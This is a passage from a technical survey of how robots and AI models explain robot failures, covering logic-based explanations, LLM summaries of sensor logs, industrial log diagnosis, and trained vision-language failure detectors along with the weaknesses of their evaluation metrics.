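Lignos and colleagues tested how well the system understood commands in a search-and-rescue game where 14 people directed a simulated robot. It understood 94.1% of the 559 commands analyzed, and all 14 people completed the game. When it didn't understand a command, its reply often helped the person rephrase it. For example, the explanation "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk" led the person to switch to a verb in its vocabulary, such as "go". However, the study didn't compare these replies with a bare error message or test whether people could fix conflicting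 instructions.

Later work addressed the same problem. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019) uses simplified versions of a planning problem to find a short explanation of why the original has no solution. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) notes that writing formal specifications usually requires fluency in a particular tool's language, and that the specifications can be hard to repair. It proposes resolving ambiguities through conversation before the robot begins its task.

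### When the model is wrong or incomplete

This approach suits conflicting instructions unusually well because the robot's model contains the whole cause of the failure. The model doesn't contain the whole cause of a physical failure. The guarantee φₑ ⇒ φₛ applies only while the assumptions in φₑ hold. If φₑ assumes that a pot stays in the gripper once grasped, and the pot slips out, the robot has broken no guarantee. The instructions don't conflict, so the system has nothing to report. Lignos and colleagues state that their method identifies logical causes of failure, not those that arise from how the robot moves.

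Narrations and policy rules depend equally on the robot's model. A robot that mistakes a colander for the pot will report that it filled the pot. The report is faithful to the robot's model, but it is false. It may still help someone in the kitchen, who can see the dripping colander and so has good reason to suspect the robot's perception.

Policy rules could also help with the brimming pot, where the robot's objective is wrong. If the designers included a predicate for a full pot, asking "When do you turn off the tap?" might produce the answer "I turn off the tap when the pot is full." A person who wanted two cups of water could then object, but only if they had thought to ask about the tap.

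Writing phrases by hand for every object, action and sensor state becomes impractical as robots take on more varied work, so researchers began training neural networks to produce the sentences. Ehsan and colleagues trained one on people's commentary to give reasons for a game character's moves, and Das and colleagues trained another to explain a robot's failures. These networks reduced the need for hand-written templates, but their design did not guarantee that a sentence would match the robot's model.

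## Summarizing a robot's sensor history with a language model

An LLM can write a sensible sentence about a dropped pot or a closed fridge without prepared phrases for either. But an LLM reads text, and a robot's log is mostly images, sounds and numbers. Other software must therefore convert the log into text first, and this conversion is much of the work of explaining a failure with an LLM.

### Why the raw log is hard to use

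*I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes three obstacles to summarizing a robot's sensor history. The data come in different types, such as camera images, distances, joint positions and messages from the planner. They also arrive at different rates, so there may be no image from the instant when the arm jerked, and a program has to decide which readings belong together. Finally, there is too much data. Even after Wang and colleagues thinned their recordings to one frame every 0.2 seconds, a run averaged about 1,018 frames.

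The driverless mining trucks in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) can record gigabytes of data in a few minutes of driving. Even a recording small enough to fit into a model can be a poor input. Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub (2026) argue in *KITE* that subtle signs of a failure are hard to find among the visual detail of a long video.

Models can make sense of raw numbers when there are few of them. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) gave three LLMs the last 50 steps of failed landings in a simple spacecraft simulation. Each step consisted of eight numbers for the craft's state, an action and a score. The explanations were often correct and typically blamed the craft's speed or tilt. But when the researchers removed the simulation's name and reversed the order of the numbers, GPT-5's explanations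 became less correct, though more concise. Some of its accuracy may have come from training data about this well-known simulation, and no model has such data about a particular person's kitchen. GPT-5 also graded the explanations, although one of the researchers checked its scores.

### From sensor readings to text

REFLECT, the system by Liu and colleagues that produced the kitchen logs, processes a recording after the run ends and summarizes it at three levels of detail.

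The most detailed level is the sensory-input summary. The program labels the objects in each camera image and uses distances from a depth camera to represent each object as a cloud of points in space. It then applies fixed rules to these points to identify eight kinds of spatial relation. For example, object A is "inside" object B if more than half of A's points lie within B's outer shape. For objects that can change, such as a faucet, the program crops the image and picks the best match from a prepared list of states, such as "turned on" and "turned off".

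The result is a scene graph, a network whose nodes are objects with their states and whose links are the relations between them. The robot is also a node, with a special link to anything in its gripper. To keep the graph small, the program includes only objects that matter to the task and objects near them.

The program keeps objects in its graph after the camera turns away, but it assumes that only the robot moves things. If somebody took the pot off the stove while the camera was facing away, the graph could still show the pot there.

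Sound gets similar treatment. The program discards quiet stretches and compares each remaining clip s with a list L of labels, such as "something drops". Pretrained networks turn the clip and each label l into vectors, f₁(s) and f₂(l), and the program chooses the label whose vector points in the most similar direction:

l* = argmax_{l ∈ L} f₁(s)·f₂(l) / (‖f₁(s)‖ ‖f₂(l)‖)

Sound can reveal things the camera can't see, such as a burner lighting under a pot. But the formula always returns a label from the list, so it mislabels any sound the list doesn't include.

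The event-based summary keeps only key frames, which are those where the scene graph has changed, a sound has started or stopped, or the robot has finished a subgoal (one step of its plan). The program turns each key frame into text by filling in a template with the time, action, visible objects, relations and sound. REFLECT still uses templates to describe what the robot sensed, but it uses the LLM to explain why the robot failed.

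The shortest level, the subgoal-based summary, keeps only the observations from the end of each subgoal.

### Finding the failure in the summary

The LLM, GPT-4 in these tests, starts with the shortest level. For each subgoal, the program asks it whether the observations show that the robot succeeded. In the run with the dropped pot, the check goes like this:

| Time | Subgoal | What the robot observed at the end | Achieved? |
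|---|---|---|---|
| 00:18 | Pick up the pot | Pot in the gripper | Yes |
| 00:25 | Put the pot in the sink | Empty pot in the sink | Yes |
| 00:28 | Turn on the faucet | Full pot, sound of running water | Yes |
| 00:31 | Turn off the faucet | Full pot, faucet off | Yes |
| 00:34 | Pick up the pot | Pot in the gripper | Yes |
| 00:44 | Put the pot on the fourth burner | Four unlit burners, nothing in the gripper | No |

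The drop isn't in the table because it happened between two subgoals. But the "No" at 00:44 starts what Liu and colleagues call execution analysis. The program gives the LLM the event-based summary up to that moment and asks what happened and why. This summary includes the drop at 00:36, which the LLM names as the cause. When Liu and colleagues withheld the event-based summary, the LLM could infer only that the pot wasn't in the gripper.

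If every subgoal succeeded but the task failed, the program moves to planning analysis. It gives the LLM the plan, the final scene and a written condition for success, and asks what was wrong with the plan. In the wrong-burner run, the final scene showed the LLM that the pot and the flame were on different burners.

The two branches don't separate planning errors from execution errors perfectly. In another run, the robot couldn't pick up an egg because the fridge was closed. The failed subgoal triggers execution analysis, even if the underlying mistake was a plan with no step for opening the fridge. This may not matter much to a listener, since the LLM's explanation can still mention the closed fridge. The lack of a branch for a wrong objective matters more, because people write the success condition in advance and the LLM isn't asked to check it.

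### How often the explanations were right

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on RoboFail, their dataset of 130 failures. They created 100 in a household simulator by introducing faults into ten tasks. For the other 30, a person steered a real robot arm by remote control in a toy kitchen, imitating a robot that follows a plan and fails. People then compared each of REFLECT's explanations with a written account of the true cause and decided by majority whether it was correct.

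| | Execution failures, simulated | Planning failures, simulated | Execution failures, real | Planning failures, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct explanation | 88.4% | 84.2% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct time of failure | 96.0% | 80.7% | 93.8% | 78.6% |
| Correction plan worked | 79.1% | 80.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Correction plan worked without an explanation | 41.9% | 56.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

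The simulated results are optimistic because the simulator gave REFLECT an exact list of the objects present and their states. With a real camera, the software had to recognize the objects and their states, and it sometimes made mistakes.

The real-world sample was also small. The percentages imply 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so 68.8% means 11 correct explanations out of 16. REFLECT found the right time in 15 of those 16 cases, which suggests that it could usually locate a failure but sometimes misinterpreted it. Without sound, it explained only 8 of the 16 correctly. It explained just one correctly when captions from BLIP-2, a general image-captioning model, replaced the scene-graph text. One BLIP-2 caption mentioned a robot holding a bowl in a kitchen but left out the open fridge door and the apple in a second bowl.

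Every run in RoboFail is a failure, so these tests can't show how often REFLECT would find fault with a successful run.

To test whether explanations help with repair, Liu and colleagues had an LLM write a correction plan and ran it in the simulator. In one case, the robot couldn't put a mug in the coffee machine because a cup was in the way. With the explanation, the LLM wrote a plan to move the cup first. Without it, the LLM repeated the original plan, even though it was given the final scene and the goal.

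But the variant with more correct explanations was not always better for repair. With the subgoal-based summary alone, 76.7% of explanations for simulated execution failures were correct, but only 51.2% of the correction plans worked. When an LLM wrote the summary in place of the fixed rules, only 55.8% of explanations were correct, yet 65.1% of the plans worked. This may be because explanations like "the pot was not in the gripper" count as correct but give little guidance on what to do.

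When an LLM summarizes freely, it can also leave out details needed to explain the failure. In the egg example, the summary mentioned the robot's attempts to pick up the egg but not the closed fridge, so the explanation missed the cause.

The explanations also depended on the choice of LLM. In one run, the robot switched on a toaster before putting the bread in, and the slice ended up on top of the toaster. GPT-4's explanation correctly identified the order of the steps as the error. The explanation from GPT-3.5, an older model, mentioned only that the bread hadn't gone into the toaster.

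REFLECT is weakest on faults in the robot's movements, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Its summary of the pot run omits how tightly the gripper closed and how fast the arm moved, so it records the drop but not why the pot slipped.

### Adding the robot's own body

Wang and colleagues' system, RONAR, describes some of this missing information in words. It also narrates as the robot works, so a person can follow a task before anything fails.

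RONAR first selects key events. It measures how much the camera image and the robot's joints change from frame to frame, and keeps a running total of changes that are larger than average. When the total passes a threshold, RONAR marks a key event and resets the total. It also marks one whenever the robot moves to a new step of its plan.

At the threshold Wang and colleagues chose, this cut the average run from about 1,018 frames to 30, but only 62% of failures had a key event within 1.5 seconds of them. Using only changes of plan step would have caught 57% with 12 frames, so tracking movement added little at this setting. A much lower threshold caught 74% but kept 251 frames. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, whose KITE also selects frames by movement, warn that this approach can miss very brief failures or those with little motion. For example, a robot that smoothly puts a pot on the wrong burner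 might not trigger a key event until the step ends.

For each key event, an LLM helps write three separate summaries:

- The environment summary lists nearby objects with their distances and positions, such as a stool 0.93 meters in front of the robot.
- The internal summary translates readings from the robot's joints. An arm at 19% of its maximum extension becomes "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much."
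- The planning summary gives the task, the current step and the outcome of every earlier step, which can help connect a failure with something that went wrong several steps before.

The LLM combines these with the narration so far, which keeps it from repeating itself. The user can choose from three modes. Alert mode mentions only what needs attention, Info mode gives a short account without numbers or part names, and Debug mode includes everything. The modes resemble the settings that Rosenthal and colleagues offered for route narrations.

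The internal summary helps with failures that the camera can't show. In one run, the robot's extended arm caught on a chair outside the camera's view. From the image alone, the robot seemed to have trouble finding the sink. RONAR's narration included the extended arm, the quick turn, and a warning that something might be in the way.

Wang and colleagues recorded 70 runs of a wheeled, one-armed robot in a home, where it put a cup in a sink, microwaved food, hung up a hat and collected dirty clothes. The recordings include more than 70 failures, most of them in handling objects. Experts compared the explanations with written accounts of the causes. RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT and identified when they happened about equally well, but REFLECT was at a disadvantage because the robot had no microphone. RONAR also did about 11% better than GPT-4o given all the raw data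 as text, and 29% better than GPT-4o used as a VLM on the raw data.

These figures don't reflect how hard it is to find the failure, because Wang and colleagues told each system which key event to explain. They tested one robot in one home, though they also studied whether 24 people could find failures using the narrations. RONAR's repeated calls to an LLM made it slow and costly.

### Whether newer models still need a summary

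REFLECT and RONAR used models from the GPT-4 generation, and newer models can handle far more video and text. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries still help. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to find the onset of each failure, roughly the moment of the first error the robot never recovered from. In one run, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill became visible only at 16.4 seconds.

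The model received the recordings in three forms. The first was video alone, at one frame per second. The second added the raw gripper and arm readings as a table of numbers. For the third, ProTracer used changes in the gripper and arm to choose the important frames, then described the readings between them in words.

| What Gemini 3.1 Pro received | Onset within 0.5 s, short runs | Onset within 0.5 s, long runs | Correct type of failure, short runs |
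|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 27.8% | 8.8% | 49.5% |
| Video and raw sensor readings | 48.0% | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| Selected frames and readings in words (ProTracer) | 71.2% | 40.4% | 72.9% |

The newer model could use raw readings, but it did considerably better when software had organized them first. Dong and colleagues found the same advantage in locating onsets with GPT-5.6 and two Qwen models. A summary mattered much less for telling whether a short run had failed at all. Gemini got this right 95.8% of the time from video alone. On the long runs, which averaged 54 seconds, its accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 87% for ProTracer.

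ProTracer uses fixed rules to describe movement, partly because rules can't introduce made-up events. When Dong and colleagues removed the sensor readings, the share of failure onsets located to within half a second fell from 71.2% to 30.8%. When they removed the images, the share of failure types identified correctly fell to 15%. The gripper's readings can show when it opened, but not whether it was holding a pot or a colander.

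KITE relies on images alone. It selects up to eight frames, labels the objects in them and adds a simple sketch of the scene from above, with notes on whether the gripper seems to have gained or lost contact with something. With these inputs, an older and smaller VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognized failures in simulated runs 88% of the time, up from 52%, and identified the type of failure 44% of the time, up from 26%. On real robots, the two rates rose by only one and five percentage points. When Dong and colleagues ran KITE with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model placed just 14.5% of failure onsets within half a second of the correct time, fewer than it did with plain video.

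Other recent systems produce explanations for the robot or its engineers. *Embodied-Harness* (2026) has a model examine each failed attempt and assign the problem to one of five categories, such as contact with objects or keeping track of progress, to guide the robot's next try. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) presents a method that explains each failure in a large collection, then groups similar explanations to find recurring problems. An engineer could use the groups to decide what data to collect next, but the individual explanations matter more to someone at home with one failed robot.

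### Logs from industrial robots

Researchers chose or staged most of the failures in these household tests. *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) uses real failures instead. Its dataset, SYSDIAGBENCH, contains 2,585 support tickets from the robot maker ABB, all for problems that support engineers couldn't solve and had passed on to the product team. A model receives the customer's description and three log files and has to state the root cause.

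These logs are already text, but they still need shortening because they averaged 68,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per ticket. The researchers kept only errors and warnings from the main event log, and only the lines around them from the other two files. They also removed timestamps and repeated lines, and replaced numeric error codes with descriptions. These steps reduced the average to 16,000 tokens.

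A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on past tickets outperformed GPT-4, scoring 3.27 to GPT-4's 2.52 on a scale from 1 to 10 for similarity to the reference cause. Both scores are low, and the comparison may favor the smaller model. GPT-4 had extracted the reference causes from the experts' discussions, and the smaller model had trained on thousands of causes extracted the same way, so it may have learned their usual phrasing as well as how to diagnose faults.

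The reference causes were also unreliable. Ten ABB experts reviewed a sample and judged the reference correct or possibly correct in only 49% of cases. They were highly confident in their own diagnoses just 32% of the time, so the right explanation for many of these faults was uncertain. In about half the cases, they rated the causes from the two best trained models at least as highly as the references.

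Seegers and colleagues studied 12 incidents with Volvo's driverless trucks and had the advantage of knowing how engineers eventually fixed each fault. Ordinary software picked out unusual signals and events from the recording, and an LLM condensed these into a timeline. Several copies of the model then looked for causes separately, and the system ranked causes higher if more than one copy found them. The system included the faulty file in its top three suggestions in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 8 for a single copy with the same tools. It cost about $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single copy.

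Two Volvo engineers disagreed about how often the explanations were right. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, and the other did so in 4. They agreed more about the timelines, which both found useful for narrowing the search in 8 cases, including 2 in which neither accepted any suggested cause. A good summary can therefore help an expert even when the accompanying explanation is wrong. A timeline alone would probably help a non-expert less.

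The system also withheld the ticket writer's theory from most copies of the model. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and sometimes drove onto it in repeat runs. The truck had briefly gone slightly too fast, which switched off its search for dangerous terrain. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control, and the single copy followed this theory and looked for the fault in the wrong place. One of the copies that weren't given the theory found the actual cause, although the system ranked its answer only third. A household robot that asks its user what went wrong could be misled in the same way.

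### What a summary can't supply

A model given the right observations still has to work out which fault would have produced them. Dan (2026) tested this step separately in *RoboDx* by planting known faults in a simulated robot's navigation software. Four current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1, received measurements of the robot's behavior and a list of possible causes. Dan chose the measurements so that only the true cause fitted all of them, except where no available measurement could distinguish two causes.

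The models identified the cause in only 27 to 38 of 94 cases. They got 27 to 35 of the 44 single-fault cases right, but found both faults in at most 5 of the 50 cases with two. The instructions never mentioned that there could be two faults, which may explain part of the difference. When Dan also supplied what the simulator would produce for each possible cause, the models got 89 to 94 right. Their own predictions of those results didn't noticeably help.

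One robot steered too weakly and lacked a rule that should have slowed it down in turns. In a version of the test where Opus chose its own measurements, it ruled out the second fault because the robot stayed within its speed limit on a straight stretch. But another line of code enforced that limit, so the robot would have driven at the same speed there with or without the rule.

The dropped pot raises the same difficulty. To distinguish a weak grip from a wet handle, a model would need information about how the gripper's readings before 00:36 would differ between the two.

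## Vision-language models trained to name manipulation failures

REFLECT and ProTracer rely on general-purpose models that were not trained to diagnose robot failures. Researchers have also tried training a VLM on thousands of failures to name the fault directly from camera images.

The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras and a sub-task, one step of the robot's job, such as "carry the pot to the stove". It has to answer whether the robot succeeded and, if not, why. If the robot dropped the pot, a good answer would be "No, the pot slipped out of the gripper on the way."

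### Failures made on purpose

Training such a model takes many examples of failure, which are scarce. Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, because people record them to teach robots what to do. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) note in *Guardian* that collecting failures by letting robots run is slow and can be unsafe, and that people then have to label the results. Researchers usually avoid this by introducing a known error into a successful run, so that the error itself provides the label.

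*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) introduced FailGen, a program that generates robot failures automatically. It works on RLBench, a simulator of robot tasks that supplies successful demonstrations. Each demonstration has keyframes, the poses that define it, such as the gripper reaching a handle or arriving at the stove. FailGen tries seven kinds of change at every keyframe of a task and uses the simulator's success check to find changes that make the task fail. The kitchen examples here are invented.

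| Failure mode | What FailGen changes | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper | The gripper reaches the handle and leaves without the pot |
| Inadequate grip retention | Opens the gripper shortly after it closes | The pot falls on the way to the stove |
| Misaligned keyframe | Shifts the gripper's target position | The gripper closes beside the handle |
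| Incorrect rotation | Tilts or turns the gripper by the wrong amount | The pot arrives at an angle and spills |
| Missing rotation | Stops the gripper from turning | The robot holds the pot over a cup but never tips it |
| Wrong action sequence | Reorders the keyframes | The robot pushes the pot at a cupboard before opening the door |
| Wrong target object | Applies the movements to a different object | The robot picks up the colander |

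FailGen makes the change that causes each failure, so it can fill in a template for the reason, such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle." This produced 49,000 image-question pairs from 79 tasks.

AHA receives each run as a single image, a grid of smaller pictures with a row for each camera viewpoint and a column for each keyframe. Columns for keyframes the robot hasn't reached yet are white. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on these grids. They mixed in 665,000 ordinary conversations about pictures and 100,000 exercises in locating objects so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

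AHA was tested on ten RLBench tasks that it had not been trained on, four tasks in another simulator, ManiSkill, and real-robot failures from Liu and colleagues' RoboFail dataset. Another language model scored how well each answer matched a reference answer from 0 to 1, a measure called fuzzy match.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o shown five examples | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct yes or no, new RLBench tasks | 50.0% | 61.1% | 70.2% |
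| Correct yes or no, ManiSkill | 68.8% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Correct yes or no, RoboFail | 55.4% | 57.1% | 64.3% |
| Fuzzy match, new RLBench tasks | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| Fuzzy match, ManiSkill | 0.453 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| Fuzzy match, RoboFail | 0.438 | 0.418 | 0.465 |

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4o is several generations old. Even in 2024, AHA's advantage was mostly in detecting whether a robot had failed. Its answers scored barely higher on fuzzy match than those of GPT-4o given five examples.

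Duan and colleagues also put AHA into three systems that other programs run:

- Eureka has an LLM write a reward function, the formula that scores a robot's behavior while it learns by trial and error, and then revise it. With AHA explaining the failed runs, the robots' success rate on five simulated tasks was about 22% higher than with GPT-4o explaining them.
- PRoC3S has an LLM write a program that proposes plans, then tries them in a simulator. AHA explained the plans that failed and checked those that seemed to work. Success was 36.7% higher than with GPT-4o, over three tasks with ten trials each.
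- Manipulate-Anything checks each sub-task before the robot moves on to the next. Replacing GPT-4V with AHA as the checker raised success by about 5%.

The last system mainly needs AHA's yes-or-no answer. The other two show that AHA's explanations can help an LLM that writes code, though phrases like "incorrect roll angle" may be less useful to a homeowner than to an LLM.

### What later models changed

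AHA was trained only on simulated failures. Pacaud and colleagues built a dataset of 36,000 examples from simulated and real runs, and used it to train Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks plans as well as actions. To check a plan, Guardian takes the instruction, a picture of the scene and the proposed steps, and judges before the robot moves whether the steps would work. To make bad plans for the dataset, a program removed steps, swapped them or added contradictory ones, and an LLM changed an object or a destination.

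Pacaud and colleagues couldn't change what the robot did in real recordings, for example by loosening the gripper, so they kept the pictures and changed the instructions. A recording of a robot putting a pot on a stove becomes a failure if the instruction now reads "put the pot in the sink". They also made failures by replacing the final picture with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. A model can detect this kind of failure just by noticing that the two pictures are identical, which they would almost never be after a real attempt.

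Guardian describes each picture before it answers. A larger VLM, given the correct answers, wrote the training examples for this reasoning. The written reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 83% on actions and from 78% to 84% on plans, but it increased the time per answer from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds. Guardian also receives each camera picture separately, at full size. When Pacaud and colleagues tiled the pictures into a grid, as AHA does, accuracy on actions fell from 83% to 74%.

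On real-robot actions from RoboFail, Guardian was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. Duan and colleagues had measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 55% on their adaptation of the same dataset. The two groups prepared the data and the questions differently, which seems to have affected the scores more than whether a model was trained for the task.

Guardian detected 86% of the failures in which the gripper never closed, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object but left it in the wrong place or state, as with the pot on the wrong burner. People in the study by Violette and colleagues also tended to miss failures that looked smooth.

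Guardian raised a simulated robot's success rate on ten new tasks from 45% to 54% when used as a checker. The robot could replan or retry up to three times when the checker reported a failure. The same VLM raised success to 49% without any failure training, and to 51% with training but no written reasoning. The written reasoning therefore added about three percentage points, though some of that gain may come from better detection rather than from advice to the planner.

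I-FailSense, another VLM from 2025, focuses on cases in which a robot does something other than what it was instructed to do. Pacaud and colleagues found that the released version classified 43% of RoboFail actions correctly. After they retrained it on Guardian's examples, it reached 76%, so the choice of failures in the training data made a large difference.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, used real failures rather than synthetic ones. They recorded a two-armed robot attempting 100 tasks in 5,202 runs, 4,545 of which failed. From these runs they made 58,128 questions to train and test a model called ViFailback-8B. The questions cover whether the robot failed, when and at which step, what type of failure it was, why it happened and how to correct it.

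Annotators drew seven kinds of symbol on the video frames to save typing. A straight arrow shows which way the gripper should move, with red for forward or backward, green for left or right, and blue for up or down. A curved arrow shows rotation. Other marks identify the correct object, show two things that should line up, or indicate that the gripper should open, close, stop or go back. A large VLM then turned the marks and labels into written reasons, which people checked and corrected.

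ViFailback-8B also learned to draw the symbols. This matters because several VLAs hardly respond to corrections in words, as Park and colleagues found. In 63 real trials per method, a VLA alone succeeded about half the time. When ViFailback-8B monitored the robot and drew corrections, success rose to 73% with a VLA trained to follow the symbols, and to 75% when a separate controller carried out the corrections. An arrow on a picture might also suit a person who doesn't know the robot's vocabulary, but Zeng and colleagues tested the symbols only on robots.

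When failures occur naturally, written reasons are the hardest part of the data to collect. A warehouse robot's logs often show whether a transfer succeeded, but a person has to watch the video to explain why it failed. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, designed ARMOR for this situation. For one warehouse dataset, they trained it on 3,000 runs labeled only as success or failure and 600 with a written reason.

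ARMOR produces the yes or no and the reason through separate outputs, then revises both over several rounds. In each round it sees its previous verdict and reason along with the video. It makes three parallel attempts and gives each an uncertainty score

C = H_detect + λ H_reason,

where the two H terms measure how uncertain the model is about its verdict and about the words of its reason, and λ is 0.1. It stops when the lowest C no longer falls, and returns the answer with that score. Revision helped a great deal on simulated tasks, where the fuzzy match for reasons rose from 0.475 before any revision to 0.676 after one round and 0.717 after three. But C measures confidence, so if ARMOR is confidently wrong in one attempt and hesitantly right in another, it will return the wrong answer.

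The revisions also address cases where a model's verdict contradicts its reasoning. In one case, the object never left the first bin, but an untrained VLM reasoned that the robot had moved it to the other bin, then answered that the robot had failed.

| | Claude 3.7 shown three examples: correct yes or no | ARMOR: correct yes or no | Claude 3.7 shown three examples: reason | ARMOR: reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
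| RLBench, simulated | 56.1% | 91.7% | 0.473 | 0.718 |
| ManiSkill, simulated | 62.5% | 99.0% | 0.398 | 0.673 |
| Sparrow, real warehouse | 65.0% | 73.3% | 0.407 | 0.503 |
| ARMBench, real warehouse | 65.0% | 72.5% | 0.685 | 0.698 |

ARMOR had a large lead on the simulated tasks, where FailGen generated the failures, but a much smaller one in the warehouses, where failures occurred naturally and people described them in their own words.

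### How a wrong reason can score well

A program can score a yes-or-no answer by checking for an exact match with the label. Reasons are harder to score because a correct one can be worded in many ways.

Multiple-choice scores don't depend on how a model words its answer. Zeng and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about how to correct a movement have four options, and ViFailback-8B chose correctly 95.9% of the time. When it had to find the failure itself and write out the correction, its score fell to 65.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 49.9% to 26.9%. Part of the drop comes from having to find the right moment, which the multiple-choice questions provide. But someone whose robot has failed needs a written correction, and the multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how good that correction will be.

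ROUGE-L compares the words of two sentences. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Let P be the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's sentence, and R its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score is

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "The gripper reached the pot with an offset along the y direction," in the style of FailGen's templates, and y runs from the robot's left to its right. One model outputs, "The gripper reached the pot with an offset along the x direction." Eleven of the twelve words match, so P = R = 11/12 and F = 0.92. But x runs forward and backward, so anyone who acts on this answer will correct the gripper's position along the wrong axis. Another model outputs, "It closed its fingers a little to the left of the handle." This is right and easier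 to understand, but it shares only two instances of "the" with the reference, so F = 2/12 = 0.17.

On new RLBench tasks, AHA had a ROUGE-L score of 0.446, nearly twice the 0.226 of GPT-4o with five examples, although GPT-4o's fuzzy match score was slightly higher. A model trained on FailGen's templates has an advantage on ROUGE-L because it learns their phrasing along with the diagnoses.

Fuzzy matching is meant to allow for differences in wording, but it has its own problems. On the same tasks, LLaVA-1.5, a general VLM, answered the yes-or-no question correctly just 8% of the time but still received a fuzzy-match score of 0.648, compared with AHA's 0.768. LLaVA may have answered "yes" to nearly everything, or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Either way, it is hard to believe that its explanations were almost as good as AHA's. Qi and colleagues later applied the fuzzy match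 to the reason alone, so that the yes-or-no verdict couldn't affect the score, but their grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was also one of the models being compared.

Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade written answers for similar meaning, completeness and whether they would lead to the same result, and averaged the three grades. An answer that names the right arm and the right object but the wrong direction might earn 70 for meaning, 90 for completeness and 20 for the result, for an average of 60. The best untrained model in their test scored about the same for its failure reasons (60.5). Such an average could come from a model that is right 60% of the time, or from one that regularly gets everything right except the part a person needs for the repair.

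Bonin and colleagues did not use reference sentences, because they could replay each failed attempt with a correction and check whether the locked door opened. This test is stricter, but it requires a failure that someone can replay exactly.

### Specialists and general models in 2026

Each group tested its model mainly on data it had collected or prepared itself. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 models on the same yes-or-no question. Three quarters of the failures had occurred naturally. The study scored models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly. Random guessing and always giving the same answer both score 0.50.

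| Model | Trained to detect robot failures? | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | No | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.69 |
| Guardian | Yes | 0.63 |
| ViFailback-8B | Yes | 0.59 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Yes | 0.51 |
| I-FailSense (3B) | Yes | 0.50 |

The specialists did worse than every general model except the smallest. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model, is about as big as Guardian and ViFailback-8B. Failure training had made the specialists worse in the cases where Navasardyan and colleagues could compare them with their base models. ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" almost regardless of what the pictures showed.

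This is probably because the specialists learned to recognize how their makers had produced the failures. Guardian scored 0.85, the best of any model, on a set that Pacaud and colleagues had made by altering successful recordings, as they had for its training data, but it scored 0.51 on a large collection of ordinary human-steered runs. FailBench covers only execution errors, so it doesn't test Guardian's ability to check plans. It also omits AHA, which Duan and colleagues never released, and ARMOR.

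Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-5 graded the reasons the models gave for failures. On short runs from ViFailback's own dataset, ViFailback-8B scored 62.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, scored 54.3%. On longer runs recorded in new settings, ViFailback-8B fell to 22.7% and Gemini to 35.5%. Zeng and colleagues' test could hardly have revealed this weakness, because 17 of its 22 tasks also appeared in the training data.

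Adding the robot's sensor readings helped more reliably than training on failures. With raw readings, Gemini's score on the short runs rose to 61.9%, about the same as the specialist's. ProTracer reached 69.4% on the short runs, but on the long ones it still earned only about half the credit for reasons (49.2%).

General models are not reliable detectors either, and when a model misses a failure, the person gets no explanation. The best of them were often right when success depended on which object had moved, but no model in FailBench scored above 0.60 when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma 4's reasoning and found that it tended to default to success when the pictures were unclear. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with more reasoning than right ones. Cropping the pictures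 to the relevant region raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 percentage points.

Neither comparison includes the strongest models of late 2026. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) does, but its models, including GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a simulated robot themselves and wrote a note after a failed attempt on what had gone wrong. Of 1,800 attempts, 1,400 failed. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned in 88% of its notes that the arm had stopped short of where the model had sent it, compared with 16% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models may have failed in different ways, or they may tend to explain failures differently. The notes alone aren't enough to tell which, and *From Reasoning to Action* treats them as hypotheses that may miss the true cause.

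### What the pictures can't settle

A VLM that watches a robot can observe what the robot did, but it has to infer why because it has no access to the policy that chose the movements.

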